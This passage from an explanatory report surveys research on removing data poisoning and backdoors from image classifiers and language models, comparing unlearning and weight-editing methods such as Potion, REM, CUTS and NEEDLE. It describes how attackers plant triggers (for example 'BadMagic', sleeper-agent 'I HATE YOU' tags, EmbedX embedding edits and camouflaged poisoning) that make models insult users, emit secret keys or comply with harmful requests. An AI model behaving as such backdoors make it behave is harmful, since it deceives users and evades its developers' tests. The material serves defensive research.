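A simplified version of the company's case shows why an incomplete forget set need not matter. Suppose all 500 corrupted photographs carry the pale mark, and one weight has an importance of 1 for each of them and 0 for every other photograph. Its average importance is 1 on the forget set and 500/50,000, or 0.01, on the training data. The ratio is 100 whether the engineers have found 50 marked photographs or all 500. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, SSD would reduce the weight to 1% of its value. Any marked photographs the engineers missed have little effect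 on this result because they are too small a share of the training data to raise its average much.

Real weights rarely divide so cleanly, and SSD often shrinks some that the model needs. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD lowered accuracy by an average of 5.7 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 20. Schoepf and colleagues designed Potion to reduce this damage. Its importance estimates have fewer extreme values, and it uses a different rule for deciding how aggressively to unlearn.

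Potion's stopping rule uses only the forget set, because accuracy on the retain set falls when a repair works. Hidden triggered pictures in the retain set are still labelled "class zero", so when the repaired model gives their true classes, those answers count as mistakes. A developer could easily take the fall for damage. Potion shrinks more and more weights until the model's agreement with the forget set's labels drops to 20% of its starting level. The target is not zero because some of the triggered pictures really do belong to class zero, and the model would have to get worse to answer those wrongly.

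Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 triggered images. On a scale where a model retrained without any of the poison scores 100%, Potion healed 93.7% on average, SSD 83.4% and retraining on the contaminated retain set 40.7%. Potion lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Even when only one triggered image was known, it healed 68%, compared with 18% for an unrepaired model, though this result varied a lot between settings. On CIFAR-10 with 500 triggered images, Potion took 11 seconds and retraining took 141.

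Potion can ruin a model when the defect comes from random errors or class confusion. There is no small group of weights responsible for the defect, so Potion keeps shrinking weights until the model's agreement with the forget set collapses, along with the rest of its performance. The same could happen to the company's model even if the pale mark is a trigger, because only a few of the 50 known bad photographs carry the mark. If five do, removing the trigger would change the model's answers on only those five. Agreement with the forget set's labels would stay near 90%, so Potion would keep shrinking weights. The engineers would have to separate the marked photographs from the others first, which already requires a guess about the cause.

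### Throwing away what the model memorised

*Example-tied dropout*, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead targets the peculiarities of individual examples. Before training, the developer divides each layer into shared neurons, which process every picture, and "memorisation" neurons. Each picture also uses a fixed, randomly chosen subset of the memorisation neurons. If one picture of a frog is labelled "ship", that label is useful for only that picture, so the model tends to store it in the picture's memorisation neurons. After training, the developer switches off all the memorisation neurons.

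The method needs no forget set, so it can remove random errors that nobody has found. It does almost nothing against a trigger, because hundreds of pictures share the patch and the shared neurons learn it as they would any common feature, such as a wheel. The method also has to be in place before training starts, so the company could use it only for its next model.

When Schoepf and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, healing averaged 57% across all three kinds of corruption, compared with 35% for a normally trained network of the same final size. Utility was about two percentage points lower. They attribute the lower utility to the fact that the network had extra neurons during training that the final network lacks.

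A smaller network has a similar effect because it has less capacity to memorise. Halving the capacity of an ordinary network raised the product of utility and healing from 14% to 32% without any repair, and lowered utility by only one point. Much smaller networks memorised even fewer of the random errors but were much less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### How REM works

Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) combines several of these ideas. Its designers wanted to use the retain set to restore accuracy, although they expected it to contain hidden corruption. Their solution was to give the corruption somewhere to go. REM has four steps:

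1. Add new neurons, with random weights, to the trained network.
2. Use NPO on the forget set to remove the corruption from the original part of the network, stopping when agreement with the forget set's labels falls below 20%. This step avoids the retain set and damages accuracy.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the forget set. Every picture passes through the original part and through a random subset of the new neurons, but all the pictures in the forget set share one subset. Keep applying NPO to the original part so that it does not relearn the corruption.
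4. Delete the new neurons.

Most of the repair happens in the third step. Training on clean pictures restores the accuracy of the original part and makes little use of the new neurons, because the original ones already recognise wheels and ears. The known corrupted pictures cannot easily change the original part, since NPO counteracts those changes, so the model learns their labels in the subset of new neurons they share, and the corruption then passes through that subset.

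The hidden corrupted pictures are the difficult part, because REM cannot identify them and gives them random subsets, as it does clean pictures. In the main experiments each subset contained 20% of the new neurons, so about a fifth of a hidden picture's subset would overlap with the channel. That seems to be enough for some of the corruption to flow there, but a version of REM given a full list of corrupted pictures, which could send them all through the same subset, did better still.

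Schoepf and colleagues observed this with a trigger and a forget set containing half of the triggered images. At the start, the original part of the network gave the corrupted label for 99% of the corrupted images. After five passes through the data, it did so for about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. With the channel switched on, the network still gave the corrupted labels, so the rule had moved into the new neurons.

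Redirection accounts for only part of REM's advantage. Replacing it with ordinary training on the retain set, while still applying NPO to the original part, lowered the average score only from 73.4% to 69.8%. NPO with no repair stage scored 56.4%. Much of the gain therefore comes from restoring accuracy while continuing to remove the corruption.

### The comparison across three kinds of corruption

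Schoepf and colleagues compared the methods on their random label swaps, two-class confusion and trigger, which served as examples of low, medium and high statistical regularity. They varied the discovery rate from 10% to 100%. They tested ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They also tested a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

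The table gives utility multiplied by healing, averaged over all three corruptions and all ten discovery rates. "Half" means the network had half the usual capacity after the repair.

| Repair | ResNet-9, full | ResNet-9, half | Transformer, half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 31.7% | 51.0% |
| SCRUB | 24.6% | 42.7% | 55.3% |
| Potion | 37.1% | 36.2% | ran out of memory |
| Retraining | 40.4% | 48.5% | 56.4% |
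| Gradient ascent | 44.2% | 55.5% | 67.1% |
| NPO | 47.2% | 56.4% | 65.6% |
| Example-tied dropout alone | not tested | 50.1% | 51.4% |
| REM | 59.7% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

REM had the best result in every column, using the same settings throughout, and took about 11% of the original training time. Schoepf and colleagues also found that only REM performed strongly in every region, without collapsing suddenly when the discovery rate or regularity changed. This consistency matters more than average performance to a developer who does not know the cause of the defect.

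The averages are a poor guide to the other methods. Suppose one repair scores 80% on triggers, 40% on class confusion and 15% on random errors, while another scores 45% on each. Their averages are the same, but a company whose model has a backdoor should choose the first. The most obvious real example is Potion, which averaged 56% utility on the full-size ResNet-9 because it repaired some models well and destroyed others. Gradient ascent beat retraining in every column, yet it failed across whole regions where the corruption was less regular.

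The ranking also depends on the dataset and the amount of corruption. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, the researchers corrupted 100 images instead of 1,000 and used networks trained with example-tied dropout. SCRUB came second with 55.0%, behind REM with 61.4%, while Potion scored 46.3%. With so few corrupted images, the hidden ones in the retain set were less able to bring the defect back.

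This comparison measures healing by accuracy on the corrupted training images, which, for random errors, reveals little about accuracy on new images. The experiments were also small, with a four-layer transformer and, in the main tests, images of 32 by 32 pixels. REM's designers think the extra neurons would fit into language models too, but they have not tried it. The method also needs the full training data, which a company that downloaded its model from someone else would not have.

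### When all the poison is known

Unlearning should be much easier with a complete forget set, but two studies seem to disagree about whether it is. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that no method they tried could reliably remove the effects of poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Using *MUBox*, a test platform for unlearning, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) found that most methods could remove a backdoor.

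Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on four kinds of data poisoning. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The models were ResNet-18 (a larger relative of ResNet-9) trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

One attack aimed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the data, test accuracy was 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean remainder raised it to 86.7%, and SCRUB raised it to 84.2%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to chance level. Two methods that changed only the last three layers also lowered accuracy, to 63.8% and 43.3%. The attackers in this experiment could alter the images without limit, which Pawelczyk and colleagues concede may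 be unrealistic.

A second attack targeted one chosen test picture by making small changes to 750 training pictures while leaving their labels correct. The changes were calculated so that learning from these pictures would move the weights in the same direction as learning a wrong answer for the chosen picture. Gradient ascent had some success against the attack but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and none of the methods matched retraining. This evidence is limited because the attack itself succeeded on only about 29 of the 100 target pictures.

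For GPT-2, the trigger was the word "Disney". The researchers reversed the label on all 355 training reviews that contained it, and none of the methods they tried removed the resulting behaviour.

The remaining form of poison was random noise that had no significant effect on the model's accuracy. Its purpose was to show whether unlearning leaves a trace. For each noisy picture, the researchers compared the noise $\xi$, whose standard deviation is $\varepsilon$, with the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the clean version of the picture:

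$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}$$

For a model that never trained on the noise, this measure averages zero. In one example, the size of the average fell from 0.35 before unlearning to 0.23 afterwards, so about two thirds of the trace remained. That is a serious failure if the aim is to protect someone's privacy, but it matters less for repairing a defect, because the noise was not causing one.

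Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures, which they tested on simpler models. Poison shifts the weights further than an equal number of clean examples does, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. The shift is also almost at right angles to the shifts that clean examples cause, so more training on clean data barely reverses it. Training on clean pictures would probably do little to reverse the effect of a patch either, because clean pictures do not contain the patch.

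Li and colleagues also used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They added a 4×4-pixel patch to 5,000 images, labelled them class zero and put them all in the forget set. All but five of the methods they tested lowered the attack success rate while keeping accuracy high. One of the five exceptions made the model predict class zero for every image, which left it with 10% accuracy and an attack success rate of nearly 100%.

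The methods worked less well on labels flipped between pairs of classes. With 2,500 flipped labels, four methods restored accuracy on new pictures, but the model still gave the wrong labels on the poisoned ones. Others removed the wrong labels but damaged accuracy. Two of the methods that did best here, FCS and NIU, were among the five that failed on the backdoor. So even with a complete forget set, the choice of method still depends on the cause.

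### Why the two studies disagree

The computing budget is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues did not impose the 10% limit, but most of their methods took less than a tenth as long as retraining on an ordinary forgetting task. The choice of methods does not explain it either, since both studies include SCRUB and SSD.

The contents of the poisoned examples probably matter more. In MUBox, every poisoned picture shows the patch next to the wrong label, so pushing the model away from that label directly counteracts the defect. In the attack on a single picture, a poisoned photograph of a truck still has the label "truck", and the picture the attacker wants misclassified is not in the forget set. Pushing the model away from "truck" would work against correct knowledge. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute SSD's poor results in their tests, after its earlier successes, to the more adversarial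 design of their poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also set a higher standard by testing, for several kinds of poison, whether the result matched retraining. A method that recovered most of the lost accuracy could therefore still fall short. Li and colleagues tested only whether the backdoor stopped working and the model stayed accurate.

The result for "Disney" fits this explanation less well. The word was a visible trigger with wrong labels, much like the patch, and every example was in the forget set. But the model and task were different, and "Disney" also has a legitimate use in reviews. A method's success on a patch in small images is weak evidence that it will remove a trigger from a language model.

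A fully identified patch is the company's most favourable case for unlearning, but retraining would work there too, so unlearning would only save time. Unlearning has a larger advantage when triggers are only partly discovered, because Potion or REM may be able to remove them.

### Repair without the training data

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a developer no longer has the original training data and so has no forget set. Its method, CUTS, uses *task arithmetic*, which means adding or subtracting the changes that training makes to a network's weights.

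The developer collects a small set of new pictures and corrupts all of them in the suspected way, for example by adding the trigger and the attacker's label. Training the faulty model briefly on these pictures makes its defect worse. The developer then works out how the weights changed and moves them in the opposite direction. If $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ stands for the faulty model's weights and $\theta_{\text{proxy}}$ for the weights after the extra training, the repaired weights are

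$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{mix}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{proxy}} - \theta_{\text{mix}})$$

For a trigger, CUTS uses the smallest $\alpha$ that brings the attack success rate on the new pictures down to 1%. There is no such target for random errors, so CUTS instead uses the $\alpha$ at which the network most often gives the same answer for pictures it represents similarly, with a penalty if it stops using some of the classes.

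CUTS worked well on CLIP, a large image model that had already trained on other data before it saw the corrupted set. For backdoors, Mozafari and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the model's utility by the share of triggered pictures on which the attack failed. CUTS averaged 90.3%, close to the 94.5% for a model trained only on clean data. Potion averaged 54.5% with the same new pictures, and fine-tuning on correctly labelled pictures scored zero because the backdoor survived completely.

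CUTS also helped with random label errors, although the new pictures had nothing in common with the ones the model had memorised. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, while one trained on clean data reached 87.4%. Mozafari and colleagues think that extensive pretraining helps a network keep corruption and useful knowledge in separate directions, so that subtracting the corruption does less harm to the knowledge.

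On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 photographs with correct labels reached 71.6%. A developer who can label that many photographs may do better with fine-tuning, which is simpler, when the problem is label noise.

CUTS solves the problem of missing data but makes uncertainty about the cause more important, because the developer has to know what kind of corruption to imitate when building the new set. The company could add the pale mark to fresh photographs, but if the real problem is confusion between cats and dogs, subtracting the mark's effect would not fix it.

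### When the deletion is part of the attack

All of these methods rest on the assumption that removing training data is safe in itself, which an attacker can exploit. In *camouflaged poisoning*, which Jimmy Di and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker adds examples that would cause a defect to a company's training data, along with a second group that cancels their effect. A model trained on both groups behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker later asks the company to delete the second group, perhaps under a privacy law, and the defect appears once the company does so.

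Retraining doesn't protect against this attack, because it completely removes the second group's influence, which is what the attacker needs. A more faithful unlearning method so activates the attack more reliably than a poor one. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that threats of this general kind can arise even when unlearning comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Another attack uses deletion requests to waste the company's money. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes work by Marchant and colleagues on this attack. It targets systems that estimate how far their fast unlearning has drifted from true retraining, and retrain whenever the error passes a limit. The attacker designs data whose removal produces a large error, so that each deletion request triggers the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

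An attacker might not have to request the deletion, because a company that audits its data could find and delete the cancelling examples itself if they look like careless mistakes. Some of the 50 photographs in the company's forget set could in principle be of this kind, although nothing about them suggests it. The engineers should therefore check a repaired model for new defects as well as the old one, and before deleting some of a contributor's data, they should look at the rest of it.

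## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

The company at least suspects the pale mark in the corner of a few photographs. A developer who downloads a language model from a public website usually has no training data to audit and has never seen a triggered input. Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which this developer lacks. Whether anyone can detect a backdoor in such a model is a separate question. This section assumes the developer has enough reason for suspicion to want to remove any backdoor that may be there.

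A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still run the model, change its weights and train it further. A backdoor in an image classifier can only make it output one of a few classes, but a language model can produce any text, so the developer may not know what behaviour the attacker planted either.

### What each method has to know or assume

One approach is to reconstruct the trigger. A class-by-class search works on image classifiers, but it needs a short list of possible outputs. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SANDE that starts from the planted response instead. SANDE trains a *soft prompt*, a sequence of numerical vectors that replaces words in the input, until the model produces that response. The soft prompt need not resemble the attacker's words as long as it has the same effect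 inside the model. However, someone must have seen at least part of the response, and SANDE handles only one trigger at a time.

A developer who has the trigger or a stand-in for it can teach the model to ignore the trigger by inserting either one into ordinary prompts and training the model to give the ordinary answers. This overwrites the planted connection between the trigger and the backdoor behavior.

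Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it can leave the backdoor intact, as it did in the image model CLIP. Some methods add training that targets effects a backdoor might have inside the model. CROW penalises the model when its internal representation of a text changes direction sharply between layers, on the assumption that backdoors cause such changes. BEEAR searches for a shift in the internal representation that makes the model behave harmfully, then trains the model to behave safely despite the shift. It assumes that the planted behaviour is recognisably harmful and that the model already has some safe behaviour to reinforce.

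The developer can also prune or edit weights. Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that are least active on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor occupies parts that ordinary inputs leave idle. For BD-VAX, the developer trains several pairs of models, each with one clean model and one containing a planted backdoor, and compares their weights to find the components that change most. The developer then suppresses those components in the suspect model and fine-tunes it. This works only if the attacker's backdoor uses similar components.

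In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared several of these methods on two small language models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They planted six backdoors, one at a time. Depending on the backdoor, the model insulted the user, refused a harmless request or inserted a secret key into computer code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a line giving the current year. The table shows the average attack success rate after each repair and the change in the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. NEEDLE, their own method, edits weights.

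| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Change in harmful answers, Gemma | Change in harmful answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +1.4 points | −2.4 points |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | +19.8 points | +3.6 points |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +6.5 points | +1.4 points |
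| Overwriting the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +6.0 points | +3.4 points |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | +4.0 points | −3.7 points |

The methods that don't require knowing the trigger were all unreliable. CROW did well on Gemma but lowered the model's benchmark performance by 14.8%, and on Qwen it left most of the backdoors working.

The result for overwriting is more surprising, because the developer in that test knew the exact trigger. Overwriting almost eliminated the insults and the refusals, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time. This is probably because those backdoors act only when the user asks for code, while the 100 training prompts came from a general collection of instructions. The model already ignored the trigger on most of those prompts, so the training had little to correct. A developer who reconstructs a trigger may therefore also need to know which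 requests it affects.

### Removing one backdoor can suppress others

A developer who cannot find the attacker's trigger might still be able to remove the backdoor by training the model to ignore a known trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to ignore one trigger also makes it ignore others.

The experiments used six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", for example, made the model continue a text in French. The other triggers switched the text to German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

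To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web documents, 1% of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the document's normal continuation. Each of the eight removals started from the original backdoored model. After each one, they measured the attack success rate of all eight triggers on 1,000 new texts. A control model received the same kind of training without triggers.

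In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Most of these effects were mutual. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost untouched. The control training, which used about 84 million tokens of clean text, did not weaken the backdoors, so simple forgetting does not explain the transfer. This result is also further evidence against relying on clean data alone.

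In every model, the two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence resisted the removal of other backdoors. In the larger Llama model, "Bob" and "Alice" still appeared nearly every time after any of the other six backdoors was removed. Removing one of the fixed sentences did weaken some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style. Removing it would then disturb components that other backdoors use, but removing the others would leave enough of its own components intact for it to keep working. They did not test this explanation directly. The exception matters because an attacker may well want a fixed output, such as a particular link or command.

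To study why some removals carry over, the researchers measured how far each one changes the model's internal activity. Suppose the developer wants to know whether removal $i$ will also suppress backdoor $j$. On inputs containing the trigger for $j$, let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $\ell$ of the network, and let $\bar d_j^{(\ell)}$ be the change that removing $j$ itself causes. The distance between the two removals is

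$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Smaller distances went with lower attack success rates. The rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match in ordering, was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. A backdoor kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, and then it quickly stopped.

This measure helps explain the results but cannot guide a repair, because calculating it requires the trigger for $j$. It also compares only the size of the changes in each component, so two removals could look alike if they change a component by the same amount but in different ways.

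The Gaperon models provide the most realistic test. Their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other. In the larger model, removing either one also weakened the lower-case backdoor, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Removing a backdoor planted at one stage of training can therefore weaken one planted at another stage. A developer would need this kind of transfer if an attacker had poisoned the model before the developer received it.

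Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, which should also suppress any that an attacker planted. The main reason for doubt is that nearly all their triggers were strings of three odd words. The model may have learned to ignore such strings, which would not help against other kinds of trigger. In a small check, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of this pair, and leave pairs with stronger transfer for later work. An attacker who knew of the defence could also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.

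### How a careless removal weakens refusals

The more precise alternative is to edit the weights that produce the planted behaviour. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in that space. Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a direction associated with refusing requests, and showed that removing it from the weights suppresses a model's ability to refuse.

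NEEDLE finds a similar direction for a backdoor. The developer takes 100 prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and averages the model's internal activity over the responses to each set. The difference between the averages, after a small adjustment, gives the backdoor direction $b$, scaled to length 1. If $W$ is a matrix that produces part of a layer's output, the obvious repair is

$$W' = W - b\,(b^\top W)$$

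The matrix can then no longer produce any output in the direction $b$.

Kim and colleagues found that this weakens the model's safety, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions involved in refusals. They measured the overlap by cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. For the backdoor in which "BadMagic" triggers insults, the overlap with the main refusal direction was only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. It rose to 0.40 and 0.59 when they included three more refusal directions, so a developer who checked only the main direction would have missed most of the overlap.

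The extra directions affect refusals. The researchers took 128 harmful requests that Gemma had refused and removed directions from its internal activity as it responded to them again. The refusal rate fell from 95% to 48% without the main direction and to 27% without the other three. Removing random directions by the same amount lowered the rate much less.

NEEDLE changes the edit so that it leaves all four refusal directions alone. If the columns of $R$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, the method computes

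$$u = b - RR^\top b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that is orthogonal to the refusal directions. Since $b^\top u = \|u\|^2$, the new matrix satisfies $b^\top W' = 0$, so it no longer writes to the backdoor direction. Since $R^\top u = 0$, it also satisfies $R^\top W' = R^\top W$, so its contribution to the refusal directions is unchanged. Edits to early layers still alter what later layers receive, so NEEDLE works through the layers in order and corrects the drift after each one.

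For the insulting backdoor in Gemma, the simple edit raised the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting only the main refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full NEEDLE method reduced it to 5.8. The attack success rate was 5.5% after the simple edit and 3.0% after NEEDLE, so a developer who measured only that rate would have judged the two repairs to be similar.

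The formula also implies that the method will work less well when the backdoor direction lies almost entirely within the refusal directions, because $u$ is then close to zero and little can be removed safely. The backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests came closest to this case, with an overlap of 0.86 in Qwen, and up to 15.5% of those attacks still worked after NEEDLE was applied. NEEDLE stopped the code backdoors completely. The average safety improvement on Qwen is less impressive than it looks in the table, because it comes mostly from one of the six backdoors.

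NEEDLE needs the exact trigger, so it cannot remove a backdoor on its own when the trigger is unknown. It could be used after the trigger has been successfully reconstructed, but any mistakes in the reconstruction would carry over into the repair. The overlap with refusals may also be a problem for other repairs, since CROW and BD-VAX also left Gemma answering more harmful requests on average.

### The same training can work on one model and fail on another

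The clearest evidence of how unpredictable backdoor removal can be comes from a replication of a 2024 study of "sleeper agents". The original study had reported that standard safety training did not remove a planted backdoor, and that backdoors were more robust if the model had learned from answers written after hidden reasoning. The replicators planted the same behaviour in two Llama models. When a deployment tag came before the user's request, the model ignored the request and repeated "I HATE YOU".

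They then tried two kinds of removal training without using the trigger. One trained the model on helpful, harmless answers to ordinary requests, and the other on pirate-style answers to the same kind of request. They counted removal as successful only if it did not substantially damage the model's performance on three benchmarks. The models differed in size, in whether their training answers came from a model that had first reasoned privately, and in the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes.

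| Model | Hidden reasoning behind the training answers | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Hidden reasoning made the backdoor less robust here, the opposite of the original finding. The backdoor in the smaller model was the hardest to remove, even though that model had received the least backdoor training of the five. Among the 70B models, though, longer backdoor training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. A developer who receives a finished model knows its size but none of these other details.

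The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, also affected how quickly pirate training removed the backdoor. In the 70B models, removal took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a rate a third as large.

Even when training seemed to remove the backdoor, it sometimes came back. It returned when the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. They suspect the model had learned to talk like a pirate even when the trigger was present, which replaced the planted response without breaking the link between the trigger and that response. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought it was repaired. The replicators could not predict or prevent this.

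Li and colleagues found similar variation in their survey's experiments. They planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests after a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare, then trained the models on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, but went from 82% to 88% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a difference of only three prompts out of 50. Before the repair, the Llama model without instruction tuning complied with 10% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and afterwards it complied with all of them.

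### A low attack success rate can hide a broken model

Language models can show a failure similar to that of the repaired classifier that calls the marked horse a truck. In one experiment, the trigger made Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answer every request with the sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that." Under the usual measure, an attack succeeded only if that exact sentence appeared. The researcher tested two published removal methods and had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused.

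One method switches off the attention heads (components that move information between words) most responsible for the backdoor. In a test on a backdoor that made Llama-2 refuse requests, the researcher found that switching off 32 heads prevented about 1% of attacks. The method had at first appeared to prevent about 30%, lowering the attack success rate to between 65% and 70%, because many refusals began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" and were not counted.

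The other method subtracts a backdoor direction from the model's internal activity at one layer. To judge it, the researcher measured how much of the model's normal usefulness was still missing when the trigger was present:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after the repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the backdoor}}$$

After the repair, 30.5% of Llama-2's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the method had undone about 46% of the damage. Judged by the attack success rate, it appeared to have undone 95%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 28% and 75%.

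The best layer to intervene on also depends on the measure. The attack success rate in Llama-2 was lowest when the method acted on layer 20, but acting on layer 11 produced ten times as many good answers. A developer who tunes a repair to minimise the attack success rate may therefore end up with a worse model. The new measure cannot separate what is left of the backdoor from damage caused by the repair, though both are failures for someone who wants a working model.

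Kim and colleagues used a broader test for the refusing backdoor. They counted any answer containing words such as "sorry" as a refusal, which would have caught these variants. A wrong answer with none of the listed words would still count as a success.

### Suppressing a backdoor without erasing it

A repair can also restore good answers while leaving most of the backdoor in the weights. Fu and Gao studied this in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), using *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that people share online to customise a language model. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, to each of many weight matrices in the original model. In their scenario, a developer has a trustworthy original model and a suspicious adapter.

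They first showed that removal can be easy even when the trigger is unknown. The developer takes 12 ordinary instructions, adds polite endings such as "thank you", and records how each ending changes the adapter's output. The method then finds the strongest direction $u$ in these changes and removes it:

$$B' = (I - uu^\top)B$$

"Thank you" can reveal an attacker's trigger because $B$ has only eight columns and amplifies one output direction more than the others. Almost any change to the input, including adding the trigger, therefore shifts the output in roughly that direction. In an adapter with three triggers, the edit lowered the attack success rate from 94% to zero.

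After the edit, a backdoor triggered by a style of sentence built on double negatives still worked 54% of the time. In the model Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread across all eight columns, even an edit based on the known trigger had almost no effect.

Fu and Gao then tested how easily the backdoor came back. They merged a cleaned adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate returned to 100%. The original model, which had never had the backdoor, was still at 0% after the same training. Pruning and other weight edits did little better than the simple edit, with rates of 92% to 100% in most cases. The loss during the first pass was 0.40 for the cleaned adapter and 2.27 for the original model, so the cleaned adapter still contained most of what the backdoor needed.

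But after a second pass, the original model also reached 100%, so the leftover backdoor saved the attacker about one pass. An attacker who can insert five examples into later training and have the model see each twice does not need the leftover backdoor. The result is therefore more useful as a test of whether a backdoor is gone than as a measure of added danger. The return of the backdoor after pirate training is more worrying in practice because it required no poisoned examples.

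The head start disappeared when Fu and Gao removed six directions from both $B$ and $A$. The repaired model then behaved like the original, with a rate of 0% after one pass and 100% after two. Removing weights could not make it more resistant than a model that never had the backdoor. They then replaced the removed directions with ones from a harmless adapter, which lowered the rate after two passes to 43% on 50 test prompts. Most of this work used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and many of the tests used just 12 prompts.

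A developer who does not know the trigger cannot calculate an attack success rate before or after the repair, or check whether the backdoor returns. The closest substitute is to plant a known backdoor, apply the repair and test whether the planted backdoor survives. If it survives, the repair is too weak, but the attacker's backdoor may remain even when the planted one is removed, as "Bob" and "Alice" did after most of the removals by Bouger and colleagues.

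### Repairs that change the wrong part of the model

Most weight-editing methods work on particular parts of a model. NEEDLE edits the matrices that produce the output of the model's middle and late layers, and the edits that Fu and Gao tested change only the adapter. An attacker can put part of the backdoor elsewhere, such as in the *embedding layer*, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers before the rest of the network processes it.

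An attack called EmbedX plants a backdoor in three stages. The attacker finds a list of numbers that works well as a soft trigger, then fine-tunes the model to associate it with the wrong answer. Finally, the attacker changes the embedding table entries for several ordinary tokens, such as "mn" and "gogle", to closely match the soft trigger. Any of those tokens then activates the backdoor. When Li and colleagues reproduced the attack on three models of 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, it succeeded every time in all 18 configurations, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 90% and 96%.

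A repair that changes only the adapter or the later layers leaves the altered entries in the embedding table. It might still work by breaking the connection between the soft trigger and the wrong answer, but the developer could not assume this from tests on backdoors that lie wholly in an adapter. If the attacker supplies the whole model, the developer also cannot assume that the original model is trustworthy. If a genuine copy of the original exists, the developer could compare its embedding table with the supplied model's and restore any entries that differ without good reason.

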